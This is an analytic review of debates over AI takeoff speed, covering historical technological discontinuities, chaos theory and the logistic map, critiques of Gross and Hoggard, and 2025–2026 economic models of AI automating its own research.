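Both sides relied heavily on historical examples, which are easy to find for either view. Researchers at AI Impacts tried to count them. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a technology scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining 2 points a year. If it now scores 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study counts anything over 10 years as substantial and anything over 100 as large. It calls a jump "robust" if, in the researchers' judgement, the earlier trend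 was clear enough to show that the new value broke from it.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of them. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, for the size of ships
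- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, for the length of a span
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War, for altitude
- nuclear weapons, for explosive power per unit of weight
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, for the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic
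- a ceramic superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Some of these jumps came from smooth trends. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, and faster than ships, but for years they could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. The first to cross it non-stop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped without needing a jump in the speed or range of aeroplanes. Bostrom's system with a specialised part and a general part works the same way. As Grace notes of ballistic missiles, someone watching the right trends could have predicted the jump.

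Nuclear weapons are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect, so whether they count as a discontinuity depends on whether one measures explosive power by weight or by cost.

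The *Great Eastern* shows that the answer can also depend on the choice of curve. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend based on British warships. But those warships had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It was a commercial failure, and Grace's impression is that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

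Jumps were most common in what the study calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. People value these features, but they are usually not the main purpose of the work. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother in whatever people are really trying to improve. But only six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and Grace lists how effort affects smoothness among the questions still to be investigated.

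### From past technologies to AI

In a typical year, a given trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump, or about 1% in a decade. But a takeoff covers a huge amount of progress in a short time, so it may be more relevant that such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. This pattern suggests that if AI did jump, faster progress would be likely to follow.

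These figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its researchers deliberately looked for discontinuous technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* criticises this selection and uses a separate sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which showed big discontinuities. Its author guesses that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, or 8% of the sample, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied.

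The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress. This is weaker evidence of smoothness than it seems. If performance doubles every year, ten years' progress is about a thousandfold improvement. A fivefold jump overnight would be just over two years ahead of the trend, too little for the study to count, but it could easily take a system from below human level to above it.

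The base rate is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the years in which people do most of the research, and for estimating the chance that a single invention suddenly makes AI much better. But like Kurzweil's computing data, it comes entirely from technologies that people designed, so it cannot show how quickly AI would improve once AI was doing the research.

### Two axes

Christiano's use of "slow" for growth of 19% a year and rising has annoyed many readers. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* warns that people will take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though it has no sudden jumps.

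The table shows separately how long each author expects the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence to take and whether he expects progress to be continuous.

| Author | Duration | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 16 years | Continuous throughout |
| Christiano | A few years | Continuous, with growth that keeps accelerating |
| Bostrom (2014) | Probably years at most, possibly minutes | Continuous in both worked examples, though he allows for jumps |
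| Yudkowsky | Hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting | Thresholds make the effects abrupt, even if some measure rises smoothly |

Kurzweil and Bostrom are far apart on duration and much closer on continuity, since even Bostrom's explosive example follows a steep but unbroken curve.

AI Impacts' measure shows why that example nevertheless seems like a break. After the crossover, a thousandfold gain takes 18 months instead of the 15 years that people would need on their own. Somebody who extended the old trend and compared only the start and end would report a discontinuity of thirteen and a half years, while somebody who knew the equation would report none. Kurzweil's curve departs even further from a simple exponential, reaching the computing power of all human brains 17 years before steady doubling from 2000 would. But that lead builds up over half a century, which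 gives people time to revise their forecasts.

Kurzweil and Bostrom still disagree about continuity in one case, Bostrom's scenario of a single missing insight. Under Kurzweil's plan to map the brain region by region, one discovery would be unlikely to make so much difference.

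## What chaos would do to the curve, 1976–2024

The growth equations in this dispute lead to very different futures, but anyone who knows the equation and roughly where it starts can work out roughly what follows. Some equally simple rules don't allow this. A system is *chaotic* if it follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Several writers have argued that technology behaves this way, which would cast doubt on Kurzweil's dates and might also change the shape of his curve.

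### Growth in steps

The standard example comes from ecology. Many insects live for one season, so this year's numbers determine next year's. May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, reviewed what the simplest rules for such populations can do. One of them is the *logistic map*:

x(next) = x + kx(1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its ceiling, so x = 1 means that the habitat is full, and k is the growth per step when the population is small. With x = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the population gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 and reaches 0.145. Above the ceiling, the term in brackets is negative and the population shrinks. (May writes the same rule in a different form, with a parameter a that equals k + 1.)

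Every column below starts at a tenth of the ceiling, and only k differs.

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.3 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
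| 8 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.25 |

For k up to 1, the population climbs smoothly towards the ceiling, like the S-curves described earlier. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, falls back and overshoots again by less, until it settles. Above 2 it never settles. At k = 2.3 it alternates between about 0.69 and 1.18. At about 2.45 this two-step cycle gives way to a four-step cycle, and at 2.54 to an eight-step one. Further doublings come at ever closer values of k until chaos begins at about 2.57. Beyond that point some values of k still produce regular cycles, such as a three-step cycle just above 2.83, but for most values the numbers look random. Above 3 the rule eventually pushes x below zero, which means the insect population dies out.

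The population overshoots because the rule sets the growth for a whole step from the value at the start of that step. At k = 1.5, the population is at 0.88 after three steps and has room for another 0.12, but it grows by 0.16 in the next step.

Far below the ceiling, x multiplies by 1 + k at each step. Overshoot therefore begins when the quantity could double between corrections, persistent cycles begin when it could triple, and chaos begins when it could grow about 3.6-fold. A quantity that doubles every year has k = 1 if the correction comes yearly, and it approaches its ceiling smoothly. If the correction comes every two years, the same growth gives k = 3, which is deep in the chaotic range.

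### Two starting points, a tenth of a percent apart

The next table follows the rule at k = 3 from two starting values, 0.1000 and 0.1001.

| Step | From 0.1000 | From 0.1001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.362 | 0.356 |
| 7 | 0.883 | 0.906 |
| 9 | 0.501 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 1.251 | 1.319 |
| 11 | 0.308 | 0.058 |
| 12 | 0.948 | 0.222 |
| 13 | 1.095 | 0.741 |
| 14 | 0.782 | 1.317 |
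| 15 | 1.293 | 0.065 |

The first column is a good forecast of the second for seven steps. By step 11 it is five times too high, and by step 15 one population is above its ceiling and the other is nearly extinct. The gap doubles at each step on average. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would keep the forecast good for only about ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply the gap by 1,024.

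Even when the population is chaotic, its maximum and long-run average are predictable. At k = 3 it never exceeds 1.33, and over thousands of steps it averages two thirds of the ceiling from almost any starting point. Chaos is therefore compatible with Kurzweil's smooth trends, because an average can stay steady while individual values vary unpredictably.

### Why the smooth equations cannot do this

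The logistic equation combines the same terms as the logistic map, but it adjusts growth continuously instead of once per step. As x approaches the ceiling, its growth slows to zero, so it never overshoots it, however large k is.

Under an equation of this type, x cannot oscillate. To rise through 0.9 and later fall back through it, x would need a positive speed at 0.9 the first time and a negative speed the second, but the equation gives only one speed for each value of x. Two interacting quantities can cycle regularly, but they cannot be chaotic, because the system's path lies on a flat surface and cannot cross itself. According to May, chaos in smooth equations requires at least three interacting quantities. A rule that works in steps can be chaotic with only one quantity, because x can jump over the ceiling without passing through it. A delay in a smooth equation can have a similar effect.

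This rules out chaos in the main models described so far. The four growth curves and Bostrom's equation each follow a single quantity, and Kurzweil's equations add only a spending term that rises at a fixed rate. Anyone who thinks chaos would disrupt the transition needs a different model. It could be based on the real AI industry, where investment, chip production and the ability of AI systems all affect one another, although three interacting quantities only make chaos possible.

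Overshoot also requires a quantity that can fall. In the first column of the last table, x loses three quarters of its value between steps 10 and 11. Investment could fall that sharply, and so could orders for chips or the number of AI systems in use. Knowledge of how to build the systems is much harder to lose, and a running total, such as the number of AI systems ever released, can't fall at all. So chaos is more plausible in the money spent on AI than in what AI can do, although irregular spending would make progress irregular too.

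Even among insects, which suit the map well, chaos seems to be uncommon. May reports a study that fitted a similar rule to 24 natural populations and four laboratory ones. Most of the natural populations had a stable level, while the laboratory ones tended to oscillate or behave chaotically, perhaps because they lacked many natural causes of death. The least stable natural population was the Colorado potato beetle, which had only recently moved to its present host plant. May warns that the results are tentative, partly because no species lives in isolation.

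Models of industries and economies have a related problem. In *Chaos out of Stiff Models*, Saeed and Bach (1992) complained that researchers had often forced simple models into chaos by giving them unrealistic structures and settings. Such a model shows that chaos is mathematically possible, but not that any real industry has the settings that produce it.

### Fluctuations before and after the climb

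Modis, whose S-curves appeared earlier as an objection to Kurzweil, also connected them with chaos. Keepin (1982), in *Chaos in Nonlinear Dynamics and the Logistic Substitution Model*, had already discussed chaos together with a standard model of one technology replacing another. Modis and Debecker (1992), in *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth*, rewrote the S-curve in discrete steps and found fluctuations at both ends. The usual derivation of chaos explains instability only near the ceiling, but their version also produced false starts before the steep rise. They gave industrial examples in which steady growth alternated with irregular periods.

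In his 2012 critique of Kurzweil, Modis attributed fluctuations near the ceiling to the system adjusting toward equilibrium. He described those at the bottom as "infant mortality", since a new species or product can easily fail while it is small. He wrote that this vulnerable period ends at about 10% of the final size.

The ordinary logistic map supports the first half of this. It also shows how little the fluctuations affect the climb. Starting from 0.0001 at k = 3, the chaotic setting, x goes

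0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0016, 0.0064, 0.025, 0.100, 0.369, 1.068.

The value almost exactly quadruples at each of the first five steps, like an ordinary exponential. A 1% error in the starting value remains an error of about 1% all the way to 0.369. The irregular behaviour begins only at the top. If AI followed this rule, chaos would not make it harder to predict when AI would reach, say, a third of its ceiling. Chaos would show up later, as booms and slumps around a level AI had already reached. If human ability lay far below the ceiling, machines would pass it during the smooth part of the curve.

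Early fluctuations would matter more for forecasting, because they could delay the start of the climb. The failed hopes of AI research before deep learning fit Modis's description of infant mortality. But small ventures can also fail without chaos, for example because they run out of money or the idea came too soon. To tell chaos from bad luck, a researcher would have to show that a fixed rule predicts the next few fluctuations, and a handful of false starts is far too little data for this.

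### The singularity at an unpredictable moment

The technology writer Ted Gross gave chaos a much larger role. In 2021 he published his theory of "Emanating Confluence", in which AI passes from chaos through complexity and emergence to the singularity. A shorter version, *Chaos, Complexity, Emergence & Technological Singularity*, appeared the following year.

Gross's argument starts with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1961 re-entered a number into a weather simulation with fewer decimal places and got a completely different forecast. Gross thinks modern data systems are just as chaotic, since they take in information from countless sources and nobody knows what will come in next. He then turns to complex systems, in which many simple parts produce behaviour that none of them has alone. An ant colony builds elaborate structures without a leader, and 86 billion neurons produce thought.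 Gross calls the appearance of such new behaviour *emergence*. He expects a great many AI systems to reach this stage at about the same time, begin communicating without human involvement and merge into larger systems. Eventually one of them would be able to improve itself, and Good's intelligence explosion would follow.

Gross says this will happen at an "impossible-to-predict moment". He considers Kurzweil's date of 2045 unimportant and says the singularity could just as well come in 2060 or 2145. But he is sure that nothing will stop it once emergence begins.

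This is an analogy, not yet a model. Lorenz had equations for the air and could show that a small change in one number led to a large change in the others. Gross has no equations and does not identify the quantity whose small changes would move the date of the singularity. Unpredictable inputs do not make a data system chaotic either, because chaos is irregular behaviour that arises even without them. He also writes that Feigenbaum's constant, a number from the mathematics of the logistic map, always appears in a complex system if one waits long enough, but it describes one particular route into chaos.

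Gross's certainty about the outcome is consistent with his uncertainty about the date. Forecasters can be sure that winter will be colder than summer without knowing the weather on any particular day, because they understand the seasons. But Gross has no comparable reason for thinking that merging data systems must end in superintelligence.

### Feigenbaum's constant and the history of life

Nicholas Hoggard drew almost the opposite conclusion, that chaos theory makes the timing of evolution more predictable. He uses the same constant as Gross, but in an actual calculation.

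The constant comes from the doubling cycles in the logistic map. As k rises, the two-step cycle lasts from k = 2 to 2.449, the four-step cycle to 2.544 and the eight-step cycle to 2.564. The lengths of these ranges are 0.449, 0.095 and 0.020, shrinking by a factor of between four and five each time. Later in the sequence, this factor settles at 4.669. According to Wolfram (2019), in *Mitchell Feigenbaum (1944–2019), 4.66920160910299067185320382…*, the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found this number in 1975 using a pocket calculator. Elvidge, in *Not Pi Day, Feigenbaum Delta Day*, explains that the same value appears for every one-variable map whose graph has a single hump with a rounded, parabola-like top. Flatter tops give other constants, and MathWorld lists 5.97, 7.28 and 8.35.

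Hoggard (2024), in *How Chaos Theory Brings Order to the Evolution of Intelligence*, looked for Feigenbaum's constant in the intervals between new ways of passing on information. He started with six methods of teaching proposed by Gärdenfors and Högberg and dated each one by the tools it made possible. The first attempt failed because one interval was 24.5 times as long as the next. Hoggard concluded that an event was missing and inserted one, the giving of tools to the young. The ratios then became 5.85, 3.58, 4.72, 5.69 and 4.49. In an exponential fit, the intervals shrank by a factor of 4.735 each time, which is within 1.4% of the constant. He extended the fitted sequence backwards to the Big Bang and forwards to writing.

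The table gives his dates in years before 2000, alongside those that his fitted formula implies.

| New way of passing on information | Hoggard's date | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of matter (Big Bang) | 13.8 billion | 26.8 billion |
| Copying DNA in single cells | 4.28–3.77 billion | 5.67 billion |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.22–1.17 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Parental approval and disapproval | 259–252 million | 253 million |
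| Giving tools to the young | 56–40 million | 53 million |
| Drawing attention to an object | 16–12 million | 11 million |
| Demonstrating a task | 2.60–2.55 million | 2.38 million |
| Communicating concepts | 550,000–450,000 | 503,000 |
| Explaining how concepts are related | 120,000–90,000 | 106,000 |
| Telling stories in a full language | 26,000–20,000 | 22,400 |
| Reading and writing | 4,600–4,500 | 4,734 |

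Hoggard's paper gives 2.57 million for demonstration and 25,000 for storytelling, but neither number follows from his formula. The formula gives 2.38 million for demonstration, and the difference matters a little because that figure, unlike 2.57 million, lies outside the range of his evidence.

The original list is a strength because Gärdenfors and Högberg mention no mathematical pattern, so they didn't choose their events to fit one. Hoggard's later choices are less independent. He added the gift of tools after seeing the gap. Sticks and stones used as they were found leave no evidence that they were tools, so he could date the practice only to somewhere between the first primates and a later common ancestor of the primates that use tools today. For parental teaching, he had two candidate fossils, about 50 million years apart, and decided to "choose the event that best suits the theory".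 Choosing the other fossil would have raised the fitted ratio to about 4.9. He also sets aside possible stone tools from a site in Kenya that are older than his date for demonstration, and acknowledges that they would be a problem for the paper if they are genuine.

The agreement with 4.669 is also less precise than 1.4% suggests. Even if every date is exactly right, six intervals with this much scatter are compatible at the 95% level with any ratio from about 4.4 to 5.1, so they don't distinguish Feigenbaum's constant from 4.5 or 5.

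Other lists give different ratios. The editors of the Journal of Big History (2024), introducing the issue in which Hoggard's paper appeared, mention a rival sequence based on a factor of about 15 and call for clearer criteria. The exponential that Modis fitted to his milestones had a factor of 2.13. Leaving out every second milestone would raise it to about 4.5, so the ratio depends heavily on how many events an author includes. Robert Aunger, in the same issue, objects that people can place any number of events on such a curve, and that it describes the history without explaining it.

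### A shrinking interval is not a cascade

Even a ratio of exactly 4.669 would not prove the main claim. Any sequence in which each gap is a fixed fraction of the last has a constant ratio, including Solomonoff's doublings, where the ratio is 2. The logistic map's sequence is a Feigenbaum cascade because the map's value oscillates and the length of its cycle doubles at each stage.

Hoggard proposes that the oscillating quantity is the total mass of the most advanced organisms, which swings between plenty and starvation. By his count, the first doubling comes with multicellular life and the ninth with writing, so the mass of humanity should now follow a cycle that repeats every 512 steps. If a step is a human generation of 25 years, one cycle lasts 12,800 years, and people have been writing for less than half that time. Hoggard acknowledges that nobody has found such doublings in real ecosystems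 and suggests that a related kind of oscillation may take their place.

The constant also describes ranges of k, whereas Hoggard measures time. He links the two by assuming that the growth rate of living things rises with complexity, and that complexity rises with time. If k had risen steadily, the logistic map would make the time from the Big Bang to the first cells half as long as the time from those cells to multicellular life. His own dates make it more than three times as long. He replies that the first stages of a cascade often deviate from the final ratio and that a different map might fit them, but he leaves finding that map to future research.

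A true cascade has an end point, because its intervals, like Solomonoff's, have a finite sum. Hoggard stops at writing and describes later events as still under investigation. He states no end date, but his formula implies the year 2000, the zero of his time scale. The formula dates each event by adding up all the intervals still to come and counting back from that year. Continued past writing, it puts new ways of passing on information at about the years 1000, 1789, 1955, 1991 and 1998, with infinitely many by 2000. Printing, which reached Europe around 1450, has no place in this sequence, though a sympathetic reader might match 1991 with the World Wide Web. Counting the same intervals forward from his date for writing instead moves the end to about 2180.

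In the logistic map, regular cycles give way to chaos at the end of the cascade. Nothing becomes infinite there, and growth does not suddenly speed up. Hoggard says that evolution would continue beyond that point. His theory therefore provides no evidence for a sudden leap in intelligence, even if all his dates are right.

### Unpredictable does not mean abrupt

Neither Gross nor Hoggard establishes a link between two easily confused claims, that chaos would make the date of the transition impossible to predict and that it would make the transition abrupt.

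An example shows how the date of a change can be unpredictable without the change being abrupt. Suppose that investment in AI, x, follows the logistic map at k = 3, with one step a year, and that machine ability grows each year by 15% multiplied by x. Ability then never falls, and it never grows by more than 20% in a year, because x never exceeds 1.33, so no single year would seem like a break to people living through it. A hundredfold increase takes about 49 years on average. The date typically varies by about five years either way, and calculating it in advance would require knowing the initial level of investment to about fifteen decimal places, which makes it unpredictable for practical purposes.

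Conversely, a curve can be extremely abrupt and still perfectly predictable. Solomonoff's loop reaches infinity four years after it starts, and anyone who knows the rule can calculate the exact date.

Chaos can produce large, fast swings. In the second column of the table of starting points, x rises from 0.058 to 1.317 in three steps, a 23-fold increase. But x is recovering from a crash, and the rise returns it to almost exactly its value one step before the low. The swings stay within fixed limits, whereas a takeoff has to carry AI far beyond anything it has done before. If a chaotic swing pushed the industry over some threshold, the change might well be abrupt, but because of the threshold rather than the chaos.

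Chaos could still make a change more surprising, since people prepare badly for an event whose date they can't predict. That affects how much warning they get, which Bostrom cared about most, but it doesn't shorten the transition.

### What a superintelligence could foresee

Chaos might also limit what AI could do after the transition. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn (2020) argues that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it, and that enormous gains in computing would bring only modest gains in prediction.

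He demonstrates this with the rule x(next) = x² − 1.9, starting from x = 0.5. This is the logistic map in disguise, with k at about 2.93. If x is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 steps. Making the measurement a million times more accurate extends it to 74. The reason is that errors multiply. If an error grows by a factor g at each step, the number of steps before it becomes intolerable is

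n = log(tolerable error / initial error) / log g.

In Guinn's example g is about 1.74, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only about four steps. Even reducing the error to the Planck length, which he takes as the limit of any possible measurement, would extend the forecast only about threefold. He found the same pattern for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, where the gain was 5.6-fold. Meteorologists he cites expect local weather forecasts to remain useless beyond about 15 or 16 days, whatever data they collect.

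These returns resemble Yudkowsky's "fizzle", in which each gain requires exponentially more computing. If everything an AI did depended on forecasting chaotic systems, further improvements would soon add very little. Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is too broad. Much valuable work, such as proving a theorem or finding a fault in a program, doesn't require forecasting a chaotic system. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a narrower and more defensible version of the argument. It distinguishes two kinds of task in which a superintelligence could barely outdo people. In the first, people already perform almost perfectly, as in noughts and crosses. In the second, chaos prevents any forecaster from doing well. Many tasks are of neither kind.

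Guinn's own examples also show that a small advantage can matter a great deal. In a separate argument about planning, he had the chess program Stockfish analyse 100 positions and found that it was about as likely to choose the best move after examining 8 million continuations as after a billion. But he estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. He adds that a trader could dominate the stock market by predicting it five seconds further ahead than anyone else.

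*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. In one example, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. An error of a billionth of a metre becomes 24 centimetres after twelve collisions, so no player, however intelligent, could plan that far ahead. But a player who can watch the ball and nudge the table after every collision needs to predict only the next one, and by then the error has grown to only five billionths of a metre.

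## Models of AI improving AI, and the time each cycle takes, 2025–2026

Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff depended on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured when he wrote. Economists' models of research in general had a similar quantity. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers replaced the human scientists in those models with AI and used data on AI progress to work out whether the feedback loop would speed up or slow down.

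### When AI supplies the researchers

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. As Ord writes it,

dA/dt = δL^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate falls by 24% each time technology doubles.

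With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore keeps falling. Jones explained steady growth by a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a given computer can run, and that C is the amount of computing available. Then L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

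dA/dt = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays constant, this is the rule dA/dt = kA^r from the earlier sections, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers from each doubling of efficiency then speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Researchers call this acceleration on a fixed stock of computers a *software intelligence explosion*.

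The table shows a case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Infinity | after 7.7 years | never |

The second doubling takes 10.4 months in one case and 13.8 in the other, so telling them apart early on would require good measurements.

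Researchers can infer which case applies from past growth rates. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. The growth rate of effort multiplied by λ then equals the growth rate of quality multiplied by β, so quality has grown λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio measures the *returns to research*. If effort doubled three times while quality doubled four times, the returns are 1.33, and AI that supplied its own research effort would keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional inference.

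Several papers also use the letter r for the returns. The returns and the exponent both have a threshold of 1, but they are different quantities. In the left-hand column of the table, for example, the returns are 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated these returns and argued that an explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagined an AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in the early 2020s, with a median of 8. The speedup is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking because researchers also need computers for their experiments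 and parallel work overlaps.

To decide whether progress would accelerate from there, they started with data on image recognition and adjusted the figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Returns after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: growth in training efficiency compared with growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
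| The computing available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is only 20% above the threshold, while one adjustment doubled the estimate and another nearly halved it. The doubling was a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the later steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would give final returns of 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 would give 1.5.

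Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 60% of that range lies above 1, which gives their 60% probability of acceleration. They also simulated many combinations of settings. In roughly 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress, measured at the recent rate, within one year. In roughly 20%, it made at least ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

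In their central case, with every setting at its median, nearly all the speed comes from an eightfold jump when the AI researchers start work, and almost none comes from the feedback loop that the word "explosion" suggests. They assume that software had been doubling every three months. Once the AI researchers start, it doubles in 11 days. Later doublings shorten to just under 10 days, then lengthen again as software nears its limits. Three years of progress take about ten months, slightly longer than they would have taken at a constant 11 days per doubling.

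That jump occurs partly because the simulation begins with research already fully automated. In another version, weaker systems increasingly speed up research before full automation, and Davidson and Houlden reach much the same overall conclusion.

They describe their forecast as more conservative than Bostrom's, since he found a takeoff of days or weeks plausible, but it is still very fast. They use an estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. If that happened within a year or two, it would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

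*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives other estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). These are just as close to the threshold of 1 and fall on both sides of it, but the data on effort and results are poor.

An explosion would still be possible with software returns below 1, because other feedback loops could add to them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within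 six years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that if competing organisations share improvements, the field as a whole can accelerate even when no single organisation could alone. This combines Hanson's picture of many projects copying each other with Yudkowsky's expectation of a runaway.

### More copies or better ones

In these equations, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

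Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. Efficiency determines how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability determines what share of the tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of the tasks can raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies run. An AI that can do 90% of the tasks can raise it at most about 370-fold. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same computers have to handle more tasks. When the AI researchers can do only as much work as the human staff, automating every remaining task at most doubles output.

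Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both ranges include values below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

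Tadepalli's figure is lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but the difference means little given these ranges. The two figures are also estimates of slightly different things, since Tadepalli's model has no ceiling and counts only acceleration that continues indefinitely. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training, either of which could prevent an explosion.

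### Why A log A never reaches infinity

Under the power rule dA/dt = kA^r, faster-than-exponential growth and a finite-time singularity always occur together, so they are easy to conflate. Ord shows exactly when other rules produce faster-than-exponential growth without a finite-time singularity.

Take any rule dA/dt = f(A) that gives a positive speed at every level of ability. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times over every level, from the starting point A₀ upwards, gives the date of infinity:

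t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at that date. If the total has no limit, A stays finite forever.

The table applies this test to three rules. As in the first section's examples, ability starts at 10 and initially grows at 10% a year. Each entry is the number of years one tenfold rise takes.

| Rise in ability | A log A | A(log A)² | A² |
|---|---|---|---|
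| 10 to 100 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.009 |
| All further rises together | no limit | 4.6 | 0.001 |

Growth accelerates in every column. Under A log A, the time taken by each tenfold rise shrinks roughly like the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, whose sum grows without limit. Ten rises take 55 years, a hundred take 106 and a thousand take 159. Under A(log A)², the times shrink fast enough that even an endless series of rises takes 23 years in total.

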